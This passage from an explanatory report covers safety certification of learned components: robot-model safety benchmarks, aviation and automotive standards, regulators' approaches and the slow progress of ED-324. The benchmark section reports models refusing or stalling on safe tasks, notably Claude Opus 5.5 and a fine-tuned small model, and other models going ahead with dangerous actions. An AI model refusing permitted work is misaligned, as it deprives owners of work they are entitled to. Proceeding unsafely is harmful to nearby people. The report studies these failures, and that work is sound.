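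In another part of the benchmark, the models saw a picture and a rule about the robot's body, such as a maximum load, and had to point to objects the robot could handle. They broke the rule in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. Jindal and colleagues want AI systems eventually to meet IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard. At the standard's lowest level, SIL 1, a safety function that acts only occasionally may fail at most once in every 10 times it is needed. This limit is only loosely comparable with the models' results, because each picture deliberately contained an object that broke the rule. Training on 200 further examples gave one of Google's robotics models the lowest violation rate of all, so part of the weakness was easy to fix.

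The newest study, *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 16 models on 1,092 single images and 540 short sequences. For each image or sequence, the model must choose whether to go ahead, refuse, ask a question or take precautions. In the sequences, it can also correct a failure or call a person. A decision counts as correct only if the model also identifies the danger and proposes a workable next step.

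| Model | Correct decisions, single images | Correct decisions, sequences | Went ahead when it should have refused, asked, taken precautions or called a person (sequences) | Did not simply go ahead with a safe task (sequences) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 61.5% | 3.4% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 57.2% | 7.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.5% | 52.8% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
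| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 19.6% | 9.6% | 88.3% | 1.8% |

The large models now seldom go ahead with something dangerous, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did when the goal itself was harmful. Instead, it often errs by being too cautious, which matters in a robot because owners may switch off checks that keep interrupting safe work. RoboBrain, a small model made for robots, went ahead almost every time. Jindal and colleagues also found that smaller models, which are fast enough to run on the robot itself, generally scored lower.

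Cui and colleagues trained a model with about 4 billion parameters on 40,000 examples of safe decisions. Its score on sequences rose from 13.1 to 27.4 per cent, but the share of safe tasks it failed to continue rose from 47.4 to 71.9 per cent. It also became more likely to hand over to a person in cases where the robot could have corrected the failure itself.

The models were shown computer-generated videos and described actions without carrying them out, so none of these scores is a failure rate for a robot. The published percentages imply that 79 of the sequences had a harmful goal. By the rule of three, no failures in 79 cases shows only that the failure rate is probably below 4 per cent in similar cases. Another AI model, GPT-5, marked the explanations and proposed actions, and its verdicts matched those of human experts about 93 per cent of the time in a check. A model could also pass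 after naming only half of the necessary precautions, so a real robot might turn off the stove but leave the towel on it.

### Success is not safety

A robot can make the right decision and still move dangerously. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) therefore checks the movements of VLAs in simulation. Its requirements are formulas in signal temporal logic, which describes how measurements may change over time. For example, a limit of 20 newtons on contact force would be

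G(force ≤ 20)

where G means "at every moment". The safety margin is the smallest value of 20 − force during the task. If the force is 5, then 12, then 23 newtons, the margin is −3, so the robot broke the rule by 3 newtons even if it finished the task.

Fifteen of the tested models completed more than 90 per cent of their tabletop tasks, but 18 to 28 per cent of their attempts were unsafe. In kitchen tasks, 38 to 56 per cent of the successful attempts broke at least one safety rule. Robots pressed too hard, disturbed nearby objects or destabilised what they were holding. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) adds that weaker models fail more dangerously, and that changes to the scene or the image reduce safety far more than changes to the wording of the command.

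Requirements like these suit general-purpose models well because they concern what the robot does and need no access to modules inside the network. But testing a model's behaviour does not certify a complete system or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site, as *ARC* (2026) points out about ASIMOV-Agentic, Google's 2026 benchmark for models that direct a robot's actions.

### Has the case for foundation models improved since 2024?

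The National Academies committee thought the broad knowledge in foundation models could help where conditions vary, and noted that language models had proved effective at translating ordinary language into formal specifications. But it considered foundation models' outputs virtually impossible so far to trace or explain, and noted that these outputs include made-up facts and tend to match what users want to hear. It concluded that the models' performance at the time "falls short of safety standards".

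The argument from broad knowledge is stronger now. The models in the ASIMOV tests recognised most of the dangers in written scenes without being programmed with a rule for each injury. According to Parada, adapting the smaller Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 to a new two-armed robot typically takes fewer than 200 examples. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the reasoning model stops a humanoid when a person comes near and lets it resume only when the area is clear.

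These results come from the developer, Google, which is itself cautious about them. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Google DeepMind (2026) acknowledges that the on-device model has a limited ability to generalise to tasks unlike those in training. Hansen and Xu report that the reasoning model was 57.4 per cent accurate at judging how far a task had progressed on a five-level scale. Its average error in timing critical events in a video was 0.96 seconds, during which a person walks more than a metre.

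The committee's conclusion therefore still holds for any design in which the model alone keeps people safe. But it is too negative about designs that use the model as one layer of protection among several. In those designs, a model that recognises an unusual danger even half the time is useful, as long as the physical limits don't depend on it. Using a language model to translate requirements into formulas is safer still, because an engineer can check the formulas before anyone builds the robot. If the model turns "never press hard on a person" into a limit of 200 newtons instead of 20, the engineer can spot the mistake in one line.

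### Generative AI as a development tool

Engineers can use a language model to write a car's braking rule without installing the model in the car. Lu, Isaku and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish this use from models that run inside the product. They see possible uses at every stage from requirements to maintenance, but find that research on physical systems is still limited.

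Certification depends mainly on whether people can review and test the generated code in the usual way, and in principle they can. Reviewers can read the code line by line and trace it to requirements, and the three tests that check the braking rule's two conditions work no matter who or what wrote it. Under DO-178C, developers have to qualify a tool, or show that it is dependable enough, when it replaces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. If people fully verify the generated code, developers don't have to qualify the language model.

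That verification is hard to keep independent. Suppose a language model misreads the threshold of 56 metres as 56 feet, which is 17 metres, and then writes tests based on the same misreading. The code passes the tests, but the car needs 19 metres to stop. An engineer who wrote the tests from the original requirement would catch the error.

*Engineering Future Critical CPSs with Trustworthy GenAI Across the Lifecycle* (Bucaioni, Cicchetti and colleagues, 2025) analyses how generative AI affects three principles behind certification. Human responsibility means every engineering decision traces back to a person. "Independent eyes" means experts who did not design the system verify and validate it. "Human-first" means developers of systems that work with people consider ethical, legal and social concerns as well as technical quality. Bucaioni and colleagues want language models to assist within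 certifiable processes, and they reject fully autonomous AI developers for safety-critical systems. They warn that people tend to trust generated work too much.

They also propose treating every automated step as a potential loss of control unless someone can formally justify its result. This is stricter than the usual rule for code that people write, which mostly requires reviews and tests, not proofs. The stricter rule makes sense where nobody checks the output, but the existing rules should be enough for code that independent engineers review and test in full. The paper is a research agenda without experiments, so it does not measure how many faults reviewers miss in generated code. That number matters because a tool may generate code faster than a team can carefully review it. If a tool produces 3,000 lines a day and a careful reviewer manages 150 an hour, each day's output takes 20 hours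 to review, and a team under pressure may start to skim.

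## What do regulators accept today, and why has progress been slow?

In regulated industries, a developer's tests, proofs and arguments for a learned component have to satisfy a regulator. The National Academies committee notes that the FAA usually gets involved early in the development of a safety system, while NHTSA more often does so near the end. An aircraft maker therefore has to agree with the regulator on what counts as evidence before selling anything, but a US carmaker can often put a learned component on the road before having to defend it.

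### EASA and learning assurance

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, bases its requirements on learning assurance, in which developers carry out planned activities to show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven training process. The component must also reach a stated level of performance and handle inputs that were not in its training data.

EASA describes the process as W-shaped because it adds another V, for learning, to the conventional V-model. If the braking car's developers followed it, they would first write requirements for the detector and its data. They would then collect and check the images, train the network and test it on separate images, which would bring them to the middle peak of the W. Finally, they would convert the network for the onboard computer, check that its performance hasn't dropped, and test it in the complete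 car.

The two halves of the W expose different mistakes. Tests at the middle peak should reveal that the two-neuron network misses a child 1.2 metres tall. Only the later checks can reveal that it also misses a person 1.52 metres tall once the onboard computer rounds the numbers.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, list other evidence that EASA expects. Developers must be able to trace each version of a model back to its raw data and training runs. Engineers and users each need explanations suited to their work, and the system must record data for accident investigators. If developers change the onboard hardware, they must analyse which evidence is still valid.

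One objective is especially hard to meet. It calls for a numerical limit on how much worse the component may perform on new inputs than on the data used to develop it. Learning theory offers formulas for this. One of the simplest covers a network that takes up B bits of memory and learned from m independent examples. With 95 per cent confidence,

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((B ln 2 + 3) / 2m)

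With a million training examples and 8-bit parameters, a network with 100 parameters can have an error rate on new inputs at most 1.7 percentage points higher than on the training examples. For 10,000 parameters the limit is 17 points. For a million it is 167 points, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent. More elaborate formulas give tighter limits, but large networks remain difficult. Developers can avoid the problem by testing on separate data, where the rule of three applies whatever the size of the network. Both methods assume that the data resemble actual use.

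EASA expects applicants to combine theoretical analysis with extensive tests. It also managed MLEAP, a two-year research project to find concrete ways to satisfy learning assurance.

For now, EASA accepts only components that learn offline from labelled examples and fall below assurance levels A and B. It does not relax the requirements when a network is only a small part of a larger system. Separately from the assurance level, EASA grades AI systems by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. The braking car would be at Level 2, because it brakes by itself while a driver supervises.

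### Proposals that are not yet rules

EASA currently handles applications one at a time, using special conditions based on its guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. On November 10, 2025, EASA proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI, which respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The specifications cover Levels 1 and 2 and leave reinforcement learning and generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. A second proposal is meant to add this framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

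The consultation on the first proposal ended in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal. EASA had released a draft of its third concept paper on June 3 for a ten-week consultation. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and logic) and Level 3 systems. Concept papers describe what EASA is likely to ask of applicants, but they are not law.

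### The FAA and the cruise-level adviser

The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications before it writes general rules. If a design raises questions that existing rules do not cover, the FAA and the applicant use an issue paper to agree on how to show that the design complies.

Collins Aerospace used this route for a function that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing power. The function has assurance level D, the lowest level with safety requirements, because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins first gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its operational design domain, and its training data and process. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how the network can meet the airworthiness requirements.

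Bezzecchi and colleagues see this as proof that existing processes can accommodate machine learning. However, one of them, Cofer, works for Collins, and agreement on a method comes a step before approval of a product. The example also avoids the hardest problem with learned components, which is checking their outputs when no existing algorithm can calculate the right answer, as with recognising pedestrians. An algorithm for recommending altitudes already exists, so engineers can calculate the right answer for as many inputs as they like and compare it with the network's.

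In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics for which applicants will have to write requirements and provide evidence. The examples show what they could mean for the braking car:

| Characteristic | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the network's boxes match those that people drew |
| Behaviour | What it reports in daylight, and what it reports at night, outside its domain |
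| Expected error | At most 1 failure in 10,000 encounters |
| Level of confidence | 95 per cent, after 30,000 encounters without a failure |
| Sensitivity | How much a box moves if the image gets slightly darker |
| Data completeness | Images of people of every height from 0.9 to 2.1 metres |

All six concern the finished model and its data. The FAA worries that the planned international standard puts too much emphasis on how developers work and too little on evaluating what they produce. If two companies submitted identical networks but only one had kept full training records, a regulator that relied on process would accept that company's network and reject the other, although both would behave identically in flight.

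The records are still useful, because testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates. EASA requires independent performance tests too, so the two regulators differ mainly in emphasis. But a manufacturer that wants to sell in both markets may have to prepare two sets of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the cost could keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether.

### What draft ED-324 leaves out

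EUROCAE and SAE International are jointly writing the planned standard, ED-324/ARP6983, to prevent this duplication. Once regulators recognise it, an applicant could follow one process for both, as software developers already do with DO-178C.

Its unit of assurance is the machine learning constituent, which SAE International & EUROCAE define as one or more models together with the data processing they need. For the braking car, this would include both the network and the code that resizes each camera image. It makes sense to assess them together because a fault in that code could make a good network miss people.

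The first edition covers only models that were trained on examples with known correct answers and that stop learning before they enter service. It also covers assurance levels only up to C. Applicants must still analyse the hazards of the whole system, and they cannot use the standard if the result is level A or B. The committee presents this limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. The first edition also leaves out information security and human factors, which separate groups are working on.

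Level C is a natural place to stop because demonstrating the higher levels by testing would take impractically long. For large aircraft, the usual limit per flight hour is 10⁻⁵ for a major failure (level C), 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one (level B) and 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one (level A). Regulators apply these limits to aircraft functions and not to software alone, but they indicate roughly how much evidence each level requires. By the rule of three, demonstrating level C would take 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, which 100 simulators could complete in about four months. The same simulators would need 34 years for level B and more than 3,000 years for level A.

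An aircraft function whose failure could kill even a few people would normally be at least level B. If an aircraft relied only on a detector like the braking car's to avoid hitting someone, that detector would therefore fall outside the standard.

### What the car standards add

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, and ISO 21448 adds hazards that arise without a malfunction. ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on a system's awareness of its surroundings, so it does not cover every use of AI in a car.

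ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both documents to learned components. It would also cover an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance, which ISO 21448 does not. It leaves hazard analysis to the older standards and starts from the safety requirements that result. Developers of the braking car would use it to work out which requirements the detector must meet, analyse how gaps in the images could cause errors, and plan how to monitor the detector in service. It also gives guidance on datasets, from requirements and design to maintenance.

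ISO/PAS 8800 calls for an assurance argument specific to each project. It does not set detailed requirements for an acceptably low risk because, according to ISO, the uses of AI vary too widely and the technology changes too fast to make this possible. A carmaker that follows the whole document must therefore still decide for itself how many missed pedestrians are acceptable. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO can issue before there is agreement on a full standard. By mid-2026, ISO had already marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision.

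ISO/TS 5083 covers complete automated driving systems, so it is more relevant to a driverless taxi than to a car with automatic braking. One of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to these systems. ISO/TS 5083 was still a draft when ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024.

None of these documents is a government approval. Under UN Regulation 157, a car with an automated lane-keeping system must pass a set of standard scenarios before it receives type approval. The National Academies committee compares this to a driving test. The scenarios test what the vehicle does, whether or not its software learned from data. The committee adds that test tracks alone cannot cover enough variation in the surroundings, so testers also need realistic simulations.

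### Rules for every industry

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in early 2024, gives general guidance on AI in safety functions. It classifies a component by what it is used for and by how well existing safety standards fit its technology. Class I covers components for which existing standards are sufficient. The pedestrian detector would not be in Class I, since many of the software methods in ISO 26262 do not work for it.

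A technical report like this one describes problems and possible methods but sets no requirements. A joint working group formed in late 2023 began a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is supposed to set them. The National Academies committee listed it as a draft and expects later standards on cars, machinery and industrial processes to build on it.

The EU AI Act is a law, but the EU has postponed its main duties for physical systems. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI" delayed them so that the necessary standards could be ready. How and when the act applies depends on the product:

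| Learned component | How the AI Act applies | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component of a power grid | Directly, as a high-risk use in critical infrastructure | December 2, 2027 |
| Safety component of a surgical robot | Directly, together with the law on medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Automatic brake of a forklift truck | Through future additions to the Machinery Regulation | Additions due by August 2028 |
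| Component of a car, aircraft or train | Mainly through the law for each sector | Depends on that law |

*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, a Social Europe commentary that criticises the change, gives the example of a forklift whose AI brake does not recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes. No record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The Machinery Regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's duties on data and quality management. Until it does, manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards voluntarily, but the commentary points out that standards cannot replace missing legal duties.

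### Is the theory missing?

Progress may be slow because nobody knows how to specify a perception task completely, predict how a large network will perform on new data, or make sure that a system notices unfamiliar inputs. Regulators are most cautious where these problems are worst, which supports this explanation. A fixed model is easier to test than one that keeps learning, and labelled examples give testers correct answers to compare with the model's outputs. Reinforcement learning provides no such answers, and ED-324 excludes it. EUROCAE's report on what the standard would need to include it is not due until June 2027.

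The limit at level C fits this explanation too. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on even initial guidance for levels A and B. They attribute EASA's similar limit to limited operational experience and a lack of accepted assurance methods. More meetings would not produce a method for showing that a pedestrian detector fails less than once in 10 million hours.

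But missing theory does not explain all of the delay, because aviation standards take years even when they have little to do with machine learning. These dates come mostly from EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025*:

| Standard | Work began | Expected publication | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised standard for airborne electronic hardware (ED-80A) | 2024 | 2028 | 4 |
| Revised standard for software tools (ED-215A) | 2025 | 2029 | 4 |
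| Revised supplement on model-based software (ED-218A) | 2025 | 2030 | 5 |
| Machine learning (ED-324) | June 2019 | December 2026 | 7.5 |

The other three are revisions of existing documents, and they may also be delayed. Even so, if a revision takes four or five years, ordinary committee work could account for more than half of the time spent on ED-324.

### Separate communities and slow committees

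The National Academies committee also finds institutional causes for the slow progress. Machine learning researchers and safety engineers attend different conferences and have different norms. Few courses teach both subjects, and regulators need more expertise of their own. In the committee's view, standards and regulations also take time to produce, particularly when countries have to agree on them.

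Academic benchmarks score a detector on a fixed collection of images, which does not show how often a car would fail to brake. The committee therefore wants similar formal tests for deployed systems. It also wants companies to be more open about their data and models. An outside researcher who develops a better way to find gaps in training data may have no access to the companies' data.

Commercial pressure affects industries differently. In less risky fields, according to the committee, people may presume that a product works until it fails. Uber's test unit, for example, had no formal safety plan before the Tempe crash. This pressure speeds up deployment without improving the evidence. In aviation, the cost of satisfying two regulators can discourage companies from applying at all, so regulators gain no experience.

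These causes are plausible, but the committee presents them as its own judgement and does not measure how much delay each one causes. Bezzecchi and colleagues have first-hand experience of certification, and they mostly ask for institutional changes: a common standard, mutual recognition of approvals, joint pilot projects and clear interim guidance. But they also accept that some methods do not exist. They are three engineers whose employers would benefit from quicker approvals, so their view cannot be taken to represent the profession. Researchers could separate the explanations better by interviewing developers, assessors and regulators about specific delays and asking whether each group had been waiting for a method, data or somebody's agreement.

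### Should standards wait for experience?

The slow pace may also be reasonable. A standard records practices that have worked, and a committee that writes one before anybody has certified a learned component has to guess which practices will work. EASA will recognise ED-324 only if it reflects a wide range of industry practice, including experience from current certification projects. The FAA likewise wants to begin with low-criticality functions and expand from there.

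Regulators hesitate to approve AI components without experience of them, which nobody can gain until some are approved. Starting with simple functions such as the cruise-level adviser only partly solves this problem. If 1,000 aircraft each used the adviser for 3,000 hours a year, one year without a failure would put its failure rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour by the rule of three, which is better than the limit for level C. Reaching the limit for level B would take ten such years, and the limit for level A would take 1,000. The result would also apply only to that adviser. It would show that the certification process is workable, but very little about whether a camera network can find a runway in fog.

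Cars have gained experience much faster. At 25 miles per hour, Waymo's driverless miles amount to about 11 million hours. Gaining experience on public roads can also be fatal, as it was in Tempe. The National Academies committee wants manufacturers to demonstrate safety before broad use, rather than relying on investigations after accidents.

Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic are already willing to consider applications at levels C and D, but applicants have no common standard to follow. Caution is a good reason to start with level D and keep models fixed, but a weaker reason to leave applicants without a standard.

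### The delay of ED-324

The committee has been behind schedule from the start. EUROCAE planned to publish its first document, the statement of concerns, within six months, but it took until April 2021, almost two years after the committee was formed. The expected date for ED-324 has moved several times:

| When the committee or EUROCAE gave the date | Expected publication |
|---|---|
| By early July 2025 | December 31, 2025 |
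| August 2025 | June 2026 |
| In the annual report for 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| October 2026 | December 31, 2026 |

In late October 2026, EUROCAE still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a date of December 31. That date may only mean "this year", because EUROCAE gives it for several other documents too. The committee had already missed the June and third-quarter targets.

SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. A EUROCAE consultation that summer brought many more. If each of the 1,800 comments took 20 minutes, the committee would need 600 hours, or about nine months if four subgroups split the work and each met for four hours a week. The second ballot was planned for March 2026, 11 months after the first, so the workload alone could explain much of the delay.

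The number of comments shows that many people care about the text, but not what they disagree about. One commenter may ask for a clearer definition, while another may object that a whole chapter rests on a method that doesn't work. EUROCAE reports strong agreement on the technical content since the consultation, although it has an interest in saying so. If the committee published the comments by type, with the time each took to resolve, outsiders could judge how much of the delay came from scientific disagreement.

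The standard's delay is poor evidence that machine learning can't be certified, because the FAA and Collins agreed on a method without it. The delay is also poor evidence that the committee is being suitably careful, since taking longer doesn't necessarily improve a document. The clearest harm so far is to other rules that depend on the standard. EASA's November 2025 proposal refers to the draft, and EASA was already worried that the final text would come too late for its rulemaking.

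The lack of agreement on levels A and B matters more than the missed dates. If EUROCAE and SAE publish ED-324 tomorrow, a company with a cruise-level adviser will have a common process to follow, but a company whose aircraft depends on a neural network to land safely still won't have one.
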